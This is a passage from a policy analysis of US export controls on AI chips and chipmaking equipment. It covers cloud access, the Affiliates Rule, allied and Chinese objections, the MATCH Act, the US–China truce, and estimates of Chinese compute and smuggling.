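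The opinions protect renting out computing power, but not necessarily selling chips to build a cluster for one restricted customer. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips and that a Shanghai AI company, INF Tech, was set to use them. BIS describes its older headquarters rule as covering chips "for" Chinese-headquartered companies. If a tenant arranges the purchase and reserves the whole cluster, BIS can argue that the tenant is the real end user. The operator can answer that the EAR define an end user as someone who both receives and uses an item, and that the tenant never received the chips.

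BIS's own conduct supports the operators' position in ordinary cases. In May 2025 it warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew a cloud customer from an arms-embargoed country would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That warning would have been far too narrow if all large rentals to Chinese companies were already illegal. BIS also gave existing services 90 days to get a licence, which it would be unlikely to do if it considered them continuing violations. The legality of clusters built for a single Chinese tenant remains open to dispute, and their owners face the greatest risk from an investigation into past sales.

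The question hardly matters for new deals. At 36,000 TPP each, INF Tech's chips would total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold, and the Indonesian buyer would now need a licence because of its location as well.

### Cloud companies and supporters of tighter rules

Section 744.24 applies when someone exports chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. Nvidia's delivery of a chip to a data centre in Virginia is none of these, so the section doesn't stop the owner from renting remote access to it to a company in Beijing. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would fill this gap by letting BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items over the internet.

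Cloud companies would have to do most of the work. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects them to need more thorough customer checks and records of individual transactions. Some of this has already begun abroad, since operators have to know how much of their capacity serves Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster suggests they consider keeping those customers' computing separate from everyone else's, which makes the threshold easier to monitor but leaves chips idle when one group needs fewer of them. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that restricting remote access would probably limit AI development in the United States too. Losing foreign customers could well have that effect when data centres have spare capacity, but much less so when chips are scarce.

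In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar, whose committee had proposed a cap on China's total computing power, called the November rule "an important step". Other lawmakers want further measures. Besides the remote-access bill, ABC News lists proposals to let Congress review licences for China and to have the Commerce Department track AI chips after sale.

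Critics also doubt that the Commerce Department will enforce its existing rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes such rules, but in its press release it credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the new one, which may be a sign of the tension.

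### Companies half owned by listed ones

The headquarters test leaves a gap for ordinary goods, because a listed company can register a new subsidiary faster than officials can add it to the Entity List. BIS wrote the Affiliates Rule of September 2025 to close that gap by applying the owners' restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies.

Stakes held by different listed companies are added together under the rule. If one listed company owns 30 per cent of a German distributor and another owns 20 per cent, the distributor is covered. If the two owners are under different restrictions, the stricter ones apply. A supplier that knows of a listed shareholder but not the size of its stake has to find it out or apply for a licence. The US Treasury has long used a similar test for financial sanctions, so banks and large exporters already had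 software to apply it.

Suppliers can easily check an ownership threshold when shareholders are public, but companies can easily avoid it when they aren't. A company on the Entity List can sell 1 per cent of a half-owned subsidiary to a friendly investor and keep running it. BIS could cover such cases by asking who controls the subsidiary, but suppliers would then have to judge board seats, loans and family ties. The rule also covers companies that no official has examined. It applied to Nexperia, for example, although BIS had not found that Nexperia itself was a threat.

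The rule was in force for only six weeks. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025 as part of a truce in which China suspended measures of its own. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) added two months, to 10 January 2027, and left the public's comments on the rule for later. Until then, a supplier can sell ordinary goods to a listed company's unlisted subsidiary without a licence, unless the goods, the destination or the use requires one. The supplier still has to watch for signs that the subsidiary will pass the goods to its parent. Long contracts are harder to plan, because a delivery that needs no licence in December 2026 may need one by mid-January 2027.

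## Answering objections from allies and from China to rules that reach abroad

The Affiliates Rule, like the rules on rented chips and foreign-made ones, often regulates what foreign companies do outside the United States. China questions Washington's right to do this, as do allies such as the Netherlands, whose cooperation the controls depend on.

### Territory, nationality and the origin of technology

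A state ordinarily has authority over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals, including companies incorporated under its laws. The United States can therefore stop Nvidia from shipping chips out of California, which is US territory, and forbid an American engineer to repair a machine in Shanghai, since she is a US national. Neither basis applies when TSMC, a Taiwanese company, ships a chip from Taiwan to China. BIS claims authority over that shipment because American technology or equipment was used to make the chip.

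Defenders of the claim can turn to less common grounds. The protective principle lets a state act against foreigners abroad who threaten its security, and the usual examples are spying and forging its currency. Selling a chip is ordinary trade, legal where it takes place, so covering it requires a much broader reading of the principle. Some states also regulate foreign conduct that has direct and substantial effects at home, as the United States does with price-fixing cartels. The effect of one chip sale on American security is much less direct, since it depends on what the buyer does next.

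A third defence is that foreign companies consent to the rules, since a factory that buys American machines often promises in the contract to obey American export law. Critics reply that although this promise binds the company to its supplier, it cannot give the United States powers over trade that belong to the company's own government.

The United States has a stronger legal case when it controls American goods. It can refuse to let a machine leave California unless the buyer accepts conditions, and it can stop sending spare parts if the buyer violates those conditions. This is ordinary territorial authority, and it accounts for much of the pressure on companies like TSMC. The legal dispute is mainly about measures that go further, such as fining a foreign company for selling its own products.

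### The Siberian pipeline

Western governments fought over the same issue in 1982. European companies, often using American designs, were making turbines and compressors for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying the project. On 22 June 1982 the Commerce Department extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence, even under contracts already signed.

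In a formal legal reply that August, the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, argued that a company has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated and has its registered office, whoever owns its shares. They added that "goods and technology do not have any nationality", so the American origin of a design gave Washington no authority over the Europeans who used it. The same argument applies almost unchanged to the foreign direct product rule.

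European governments then told their companies to ignore the ban. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors, and Britain used a 1980 law to bar four companies from complying with the American order. Washington responded by cutting Dresser France off from American goods and technology. In September a court in The Hague ordered a Dutch company with an American parent to deliver seismic instruments bound for the Soviet Union, and found no basis in international law for the American claim.

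Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, less than five months after extending them, and the pipeline went ahead. He announced that the allies had agreed on a tougher common approach to trade with the Soviet bloc, but France denied the same day that it had joined any such agreement.

The outcome shows that allies can defeat an extraterritorial control when they want the trade badly enough to order their companies to disobey it. Allies have usually not given such orders over chips. Taiwan did not order TSMC to keep supplying Huawei in 2020, and TSMC would have struggled to obey for long without American parts. The Dutch government could be more willing to resist over ASML, but ASML makes the light sources for its deep-ultraviolet machines mainly in San Diego, so an order to keep delivering machines would be of little use once the company ran out of light sources.

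### China's complaint at the WTO

On 12 December 2022, China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization, known as DS615, against the October 2022 chip rules. WTO members have agreed, with some exceptions, not to restrict exports through bans or licences and not to discriminate among one another. The chip rules restrict exports and single out China, so the United States needs an exception to defend them.

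The relevant exception is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. It allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations and trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment. The United States says that each member judges for itself whether the exception applies, so it told China that the WTO could not review or resolve the matter.

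WTO panels have rejected that reading. In a 2019 case about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, a panel held that it could check whether the listed circumstances existed and whether the member had acted in good faith. It left the member wide discretion over what was necessary. On 9 December 2022, three days before China filed its complaint, panels ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs because they found no emergency that could justify the tariffs.

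The United States has a better case on chips than on steel. If military-civil fusion lets the Chinese army draw on civilian companies, a sale to one of them may indirectly supply the army. But this defence supports a control on weapons uses much better than it supports Sullivan's aim of keeping the largest possible lead.

A WTO ruling would probably change little. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so the losing side can keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it. China had not asked for a panel by late 2025. It may also not want a clear win, since it justifies its own mineral controls on security grounds.

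### The Dutch and Japanese controls

The surest answer to the jurisdiction objection is for the exporter's own government to impose the control. In January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an unpublished understanding on chipmaking equipment. Japan and the Netherlands then changed their own export rules.

Japan's rules took effect on 23 July 2023 and require a licence for 23 types of equipment used in cleaning, deposition, annealing, lithography, etching and inspection, with simpler procedures for 42 friendly destinations. The Dutch rules followed on 1 September and cover certain deposition tools and immersion lithography machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, which in ASML's range means the NXT:2000i and later models. The Netherlands added the older NXT:1970i and 1980i in September 2024 and more measuring and inspection tools in April 2025. Neither country's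 rules name China, which makes them easier to present as neutral but leaves much to licensing decisions that outsiders cannot see.

Allies have to align their controls because many of these machines have more than one maker. If Lam Research can't sell an etching machine to a Chinese factory but Tokyo Electron can sell the factory a similar one, the United States loses the sale and China still gets the machine. ASML's rival in immersion lithography is Japan's Nikon, so the Netherlands needs Japan to match its controls more than it needs the United States to.

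Some gaps remain because the Dutch and Japanese rules mainly cover listed machines, while BIS also restricts unlisted goods for advanced chip plants and limits what Americans may do at those plants.

Agreement is also slow. Nine months passed between the first American rule and Japan's, and Chinese buyers used such delays to stock up. Allies don't always agree freely, either. According to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China in 2019 under heavy American pressure. The 2024 Dutch control on older immersion machines came eleven months after BIS had claimed authority over some of the same sales through a zero de minimis rule. The Netherlands took back the licensing decisions by adopting its own control, but on terms close to Washington's.

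### What the MATCH Act would require

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House and Senate on 2 April 2026, would put a deadline on this kind of pressure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would give officials 150 days after enactment to certify that every allied supplier country had imposed equivalent controls. If they could not, the Commerce Department would act alone. *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a summary from Rep. Goodlander's office, presents the deadline as leverage for diplomats.

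Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a June draft by the bill's lead House sponsor, spelled out what the controls would cover:

- **Tools.** The draft covers machines and components that no country of concern makes in high volume at comparable quality. The minimum list includes the main advanced equipment entries and older immersion lithography machines. It drops one condition from the entry for those machines, apparently the overlay limit, which would bring in every immersion model.
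- **Factories.** Almost any item with an American connection would need a licence, with a presumption of denial, if it was going to an advanced-node plant in China, to any plant of SMIC, CXMT or YMTC already under American restrictions, or to a Chinese toolmaker. Existing plants that foreign companies own in China would be exempt.
- **Servicing.** Suppliers would need a licence for repairs, calibration, software updates, training and even remote troubleshooting.

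The process would run as follows:

1. Within 90 days, American officials review which tools and factories the controls should cover, while diplomats start asking allies to adopt equivalent rules.
2. Within 240 days, they either certify that all the allies have done so or name those that have not. The Commerce Secretary can extend this once, by up to 60 days, for allies that are taking concrete steps.
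3. For the countries they name, the Secretary extends American controls to machines with any controlled American content, or with a chip that American tools presumably helped to make. The Secretary can also restrict how foreign toolmakers use American parts.
4. If an ally later adopts equivalent controls, officials can lift the American ones for its exports. They must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its own.

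The arrangement would expire after five years. Its power to restrict parts matters most for the legal dispute. The United States could ban shipments of light sources from San Diego to ASML for machines bound for China on the basis of territorial jurisdiction, even if the Dutch government objected. But claiming jurisdiction over a Dutch machine because it contains a Taiwanese chip would raise the 1982 argument again.

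Congress has since changed the bill. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which combines the committee's June version with the one the House passed on 22 July. The text includes the MATCH Act, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Shortly before the release, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that allies would have 150 days and that companies such as ASML would need an American licence to service restricted tools. An earlier version had banned this servicing outright, so the new rule is milder only if BIS grants some of the licences.

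Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the text was softer than the original but would still stop exports of several important tools that China can buy today (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego had called the proposal too broad and said it might slip to next year (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026), but that was hours before the text came out with the Act included. It was still a bill on 9 December, though the House could vote within days of the text's release.

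### The sponsors against the Netherlands, ASML and the EU

The bill's sponsors argue that the present rules still let China's chipmakers get the tools they need most. IO+ reports that Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of deep-ultraviolet machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that over 300 are probably running in Chinese factories, where they help make Huawei's AI chips. *H.R. 8170 / S. 4281, Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), from the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, says the bill would close an "allied gap". Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that lawmakers also fear companies such as SMIC and Hua Hong buy equipment for older plants and move it to advanced ones.

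Their other argument is commercial. The Office of Rep. Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* promises a "level playing field" for American and allied toolmakers. Lam Research, which competes with Tokyo Electron, has a fair complaint here, but the argument has little to do with ASML's lithography machines, because no American company sells anything comparable. Representative Moolenaar gives the Dutch a different reason to agree, arguing that China will use ASML's machines to build an industry that eventually pushes ASML out of the market.

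The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the government opposed measures that undermined Dutch sovereignty, especially over national security. He also said the bill went "too far" because it covered technology that cannot make AI chips, according to *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. He is partly right, since the June draft would have covered supplies to every restricted SMIC plant, including those that make only simple chips for cars. The objection is weaker for immersion machines, which SMIC has used to make 7-nanometre processors.

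Four days later the EU's trade ministers discussed the bill in Brussels, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, joined them by video. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) quotes the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He added that European controls worked and there was "no leakage". His defence of European controls does not really answer the bill's sponsors, who object mostly to sales that Dutch rules allow.

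Germany has an industrial stake too, because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with optics and lasers. Zeiss warned that the measures would burden European companies disproportionately and could disrupt chip supply chains.

ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Morningstar that the bill threatens €5 billion to €7 billion of sales, though Morningstar thinks ASML could replace most of them with sales to other customers. IO+ puts the figure at up to $9 billion, including only $1 billion to $1.5 billion for servicing. The lost sales hurt ASML less when other chipmakers are waiting for machines than they would in a slump, much as a chip shortage protects Nvidia. Lost servicing is harder to replace because the machines are already in China.

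ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that the American pressure looked increasingly economically motivated. Critics of the bill also argue that ending maintenance might push Chinese engineers to take the machines apart and copy them. The engineers could do that now, but they have less reason to sacrifice a machine while ASML keeps it running.

Both the EU and China could retaliate. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reports that the Commission was preparing for the bill to pass. Since 2023 the EU has had a law that allows tariffs and other countermeasures against governments that use trade to coerce it, though member states would have to approve using it against the United States. IO+ reports that China adopted decrees in 2026 that let it severely punish a foreign company for obeying another country's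 sanctions instead of honouring a contract. ASML could then face the choice Dresser France faced in 1982, with China demanding delivery and the United States forbidding it.

Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the Act "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given the existing agreements, and Sjoerdsma flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against it. He has said that the Netherlands would try to stop the law from taking effect even if Congress passed it. The Netherlands could do this most simply by adopting the controls itself, as the Act's sponsors want.

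### China's rare-earth rules

On 9 October 2025, China announced export rules that reached abroad, a method it borrowed from the United States. They covered rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and some chipmaking materials. China refines about 90% of the world's supply.

A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to ship certain foreign-made goods between countries outside China if listed Chinese rare-earth materials made up at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. For example, a Japanese company selling a South Korean chip factory a $10,000 sputtering target, a metal disc that the factory vaporises to coat wafers, would have needed a licence if the target contained at least $10 worth of listed Chinese material. Under the usual American threshold for controlled content, the figure would be more than $2,500, although BIS sets the limit at zero for some goods.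 China also covered goods made abroad with its rare-earth technology, much as the foreign direct product rule covers goods made with American technology.

Under the rules, Chinese officials would review applications case by case if the material was for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or finer, memory with at least 256 layers, or the equipment to make and test either. They would also review this way any applications for research on AI with potential military uses. They would in principle refuse applications to supply foreign militaries.

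Greer called China's rules a "global supply chain power grab". But the legal objection to them is the one the Europeans made in 1982, and Washington can't easily use it against Beijing while claiming authority over machines because of a single chip. American officials can still argue that their aims are better or that China's threshold is unreasonably low. Those are policy arguments, and China also says it is protecting its national security.

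### What the two sides have suspended

Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, three weeks after China announced the rare-earth rules, and agreed on a truce. Each government suspended some of its measures for about a year, and in November 2026 each extended part of the arrangement by two months.

| Measure | After the 2025 truce | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS's Affiliates Rule | Suspended to 9 November 2026 | Suspension extended to 10 January 2027 |
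| China's near-ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and stricter checks on graphite | Suspended to 27 November 2026 | Suspension extended to 27 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to American military users | In force | In force |
| China's October 2025 rare-earth rules | Suspended to 10 November 2026 | Not covered by either extension |
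| China's April 2025 licensing of seven rare earths | In force | Not covered by either extension |

Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the Chinese extension applies only to the second clause of a notice from December 2024, which China issued a day after the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. China's October 2025 rules are separate, and their suspension needed its own extension. China seems to have extended that suspension too, since it would be odd for the United States to prolong its side of the truce on 9 November if China meant to revive the rules the next day. But neither the BIS notice nor China's announcement of 24 November mentions such an extension, so a company that uses Chinese rare earths should confirm it before relying on it.

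The exception for military users also limits what the United States gained. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on supplying military users stayed in place throughout. An American maker of military radar therefore remains cut off from Chinese gallium, although a maker of phone components can apply for it.

### Controls as bargaining chips

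Both governments describe these measures as necessary for national security, yet both have bargained with them. Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher, told the Global Times in one interview that the latest suspension showed "goodwill and flexibility" and that China's controls safeguarded its security. BIS said in September 2025 that the Affiliates Rule was needed to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries, but they could do so just as easily after the truce.

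The security reasons may still have been genuine. A government can sensibly give up a useful control to remove a greater danger, and a shortage of rare earths could stop American factories from making equipment the armed forces need. But this defence works only if what the government gets in return also matters for security. It would be more convincing if the truce had reopened supplies to American military users, and it does not justify giving up a control for the soybean purchases that China promised in the same deal.

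Each suspension also gives evidence to challengers who argue under section 1752 that a control was never necessary, or who argue before a WTO panel that the United States did not invoke security in good faith. Allies can make the same point outside legal proceedings. IO+ reports that Dutch critics ask why ASML should give up its Chinese customers when Washington let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China for a quarter of the proceeds.

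Under the MATCH Act, the executive could no longer drop the act's controls as part of a deal with Beijing. In the June draft, officials could lift the measures against an ally only once that ally had equivalent controls of its own. This would make the security purpose more credible to the Dutch, who would know that the United States could not bargain away the controls they had made sacrifices for. It would also leave American negotiators with less to offer if China cut off minerals again.

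## Judging whether the controls work

A government needs some idea of what a control achieves before it trades the control away or passes a law to prevent such a trade. How to judge this depends on the control's purpose. An official who wants a general lead in AI would measure how much computing power China lacks because of the controls. That measure means little to an official worried about weapons, because an army can have all the chips it needs even when the country as a whole is short of chips. Huang would count a Chinese buyer's switch to Huawei as a failure even if the buyer ended up with a worse chip.

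### The China that could have kept buying

The useful way to judge the controls is to compare China's progress with the progress it would have made if it could have kept buying whatever Nvidia sold. China makes more AI chips than it did in 2022, and its models are much better, but both would probably have happened without the controls, so neither shows that the controls failed.

We can only roughly estimate how much AI computing power China would be buying without the controls. Nvidia told investors in late 2023 that China and other newly restricted destinations had accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia's 2026 output will have the computing power of 23 million H100s, mostly judged by speed on 8-bit numbers. A fifth of that would be 4.6 million, whereas Epoch expects Huawei, China's largest designer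 of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of only 880,000.

The estimate overstates the effect of the controls in one way. Beijing would have steered some buyers towards domestic chips anyway, and Nvidia could not have supplied them all without selling fewer chips to other customers. But even at half the old share, China would have received 2.3 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than two and a half times Huawei's output. Without the controls, Huawei would probably also be making better chips, because TSMC could have manufactured them. The controls have very likely left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have had.

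### What limits Chinese chip production

Huawei's roughly 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output by that measure. The share could be as high as 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. The comparison excludes chips from Google, Amazon and smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon, which was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

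Memory is the tightest limit. Epoch estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower, ordinary memory, and the rest depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. This suggests that the December 2024 HBM control is working but came late. Huawei and other Chinese buyers had stockpiled about 13 million stacks before it took effect, and Epoch expects that stock to run out in 2026.

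Factory space for the processors is less scarce. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei's AI chips needed at most 20,000. The difficulty is quality, because SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. An Ascend processor also takes around eight months to make, compared with about three for a similar one at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware. For its latest chip, the Ascend 950, Huawei shrank each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because too many of the larger dies SMIC makes are defective. The 950 has roughly half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

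Earlier measures also contributed to the gap, so the October 2022 rules account for only part of it. The Dutch government blocked the sale of extreme-ultraviolet machines to China in 2019, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020.

Epoch expects that Huawei, with only Chinese HBM, would produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million. An increase that large in two years would depend heavily on how fast Chinese memory makers expand, so the figures for 2026 are more reliable than those for 2030.

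### Horinger and Colossus 2

Satellite pictures offer a partial check on estimates of chip output. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs to work out how much power the servers inside could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales at the time each building opened to infer which chips filled it.

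Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the three working AI buildings at Horinger, in China, have a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Of the other Chinese sites Epoch AI examined, only two seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

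The 7 per cent is not a measure of China's total computing power, because a country could have a great deal of it spread across many medium-sized sites. The figure matters most for training, which is easier in one place. An older Epoch count, cited by the comparison website *US vs China*, put known American clusters at 850,000 H100-equivalents and known Chinese ones at 110,000 in March 2025. It covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's clusters.

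A shortage of buildings or electricity is not holding China back. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centres of all kinds and put their capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. That gap is far smaller than the gap in chip output. The paper also notes that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15, which is a reason to be cautious about every national total in this debate.

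### How far Chinese models trail

The best Chinese models, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, are only months behind the strongest public American ones. *US vs China* cites Stanford's AI Index for a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the two countries' top models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The earlier figure is a range, so the two figures may not come from the same test. American companies also hold back some of their best models, so the public gap is smaller than the real one.

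Even so, a lag of months is surprisingly short for a country with so few chips. Suppose the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold a year, the rate at which Amodei guessed that training costs were falling. A developer with one twenty-fifth of its rival's computing power would then need about 2.3 years to reach the rival's current level. Chinese developers are catching up much faster than that. They can read published research, train on the answers of American models, rent chips abroad and put a larger share of their computing power into a single model.

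Supporters of the controls can fairly argue that Chinese models might have caught up by now if their developers had more chips, and that a similar model is less useful to a country that can run fewer copies of it. Still, the small gap counts against the prediction that chip controls alone would produce a long lead in AI capabilities.

### What each side sees in DeepSeek

Critics of the controls cite how much DeepSeek achieved with weakened Nvidia chips, and supporters cite how many chips it had.

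DeepSeek has since moved towards Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, an earlier attempt to train a model called R2 on them failed even after Huawei sent engineers, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In April 2026 it released V4, which it had adapted to Huawei's chips (Baptista, Wang and Pan, 2026, *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*). On 1 December it published the software it uses to run a later model, V4.1 Flash, on the Ascend 950.

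DeepSeek said that this system was already handling large amounts of real user traffic. By the company's own figures, in iFeng's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), each user received about 138 tokens a second, and the first arrived after a median of 277 milliseconds. By the same figures, one chip could take in 929,600 tokens of text a second, or 26,030 excluding the 97.2 per cent that was already stored from earlier requests.

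Critics see this as the outcome Huang warned about, with a leading Chinese laboratory tuning its models for Huawei's chips and giving the software away so that others can do the same. They are right that Chinese chips are now good enough for serious commercial use. But the announcement is about running a finished model, which is easier than training one, and DeepSeek did not show that it had trained V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips.

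Another Chinese company, Meituan, says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If the claim is true, Chinese developers can train large models without Nvidia chips. The cluster would still be modest, equivalent to about 38,000 H100s if each chip matched Huawei's Ascend 910C.

Supporters of the controls prefer to quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In July 2026, a purported transcript of his May meeting with investors circulated online. In it, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026), Liang said that only a lack of computing power was keeping China's top laboratories from catching up with American ones.

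Bloomberg had not verified the transcript when Fortune (2026) carried its report. However, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had suspended a second round of fundraising, partly because Liang was frustrated by online accounts of what he had told investors. That makes it more likely that he said something like what the transcript records. But a founder raising billions of dollars has a reason to stress how many chips he needs.

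Other evidence also points to a shortage. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel (2026) wrote in October that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". They expect it to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. But Huawei cannot meet demand in China. In *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, Shilov (2026) reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad.

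Both sides can be right about DeepSeek, because the controls seem both to have left it short of chips and to have pushed it towards Huawei. The move to Huawei may eventually offset the shortage, but for now the shortage is easier to document. The shortage also weakens one part of Huang's case, since Huawei will not soon win customers in India or Africa if it cannot supply China.

### How many chips leaked

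Smuggling makes the controls less effective, but nobody knows by how much. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted to China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total AI computing power. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined two estimates, one based on reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on reports of chips on sale in China. An analyst at ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000.

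These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk's started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch took some of its assumptions about sellers from CNAS. All of them also depend on guesses about trade that nobody has observed. Epoch assumes that the authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of the trade, a rate it drew partly from research on tax evasion.

The publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost 90% of that total. In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse people who worked for the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China, all in April and May 2025. The court has not yet decided the case. The other case involves Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could later find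 only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, but Epoch allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

How much this smuggling matters again depends on the purpose of the controls. Most buyers of smuggled chips would have bought legally if they could, so smuggling brings China part of the way back to where it would have been without controls. By Epoch's median estimate, two years of smuggling delivered about a seventh of what China might have bought from Nvidia in 2026 alone. That is tolerable if the goal is to preserve a lead over China, but even the lowest estimate is far too many chips if the goal is to keep a few thousand from reaching weapons designers.

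### Whether the controls built China's chip industry

China's government wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and its *Made in China 2025* plan, published the following year, set targets for domestic production. Naura, the country's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, increased its revenue by about 60 per cent in 2021 and by about 50 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, so its growth did not jump after the October 2022 controls.

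But the growth before the 2022 rules may partly be a response to earlier restrictions, which the United States placed on Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020.

The best evidence of cause and effect comes from an older control. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of goods with possible military uses. BIS had planned to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after public comments and a review. The paper compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with those that had imported only the dropped goods.

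The rule cut imports of the restricted goods from the United States by 89.5 per cent relative to their earlier average. Imports from the whole world fell by 55.4 per cent, so other countries did not replace the lost supply. But the affected companies raised their research spending by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Among their Chinese suppliers, patent applications related to the restricted goods more than quadrupled.

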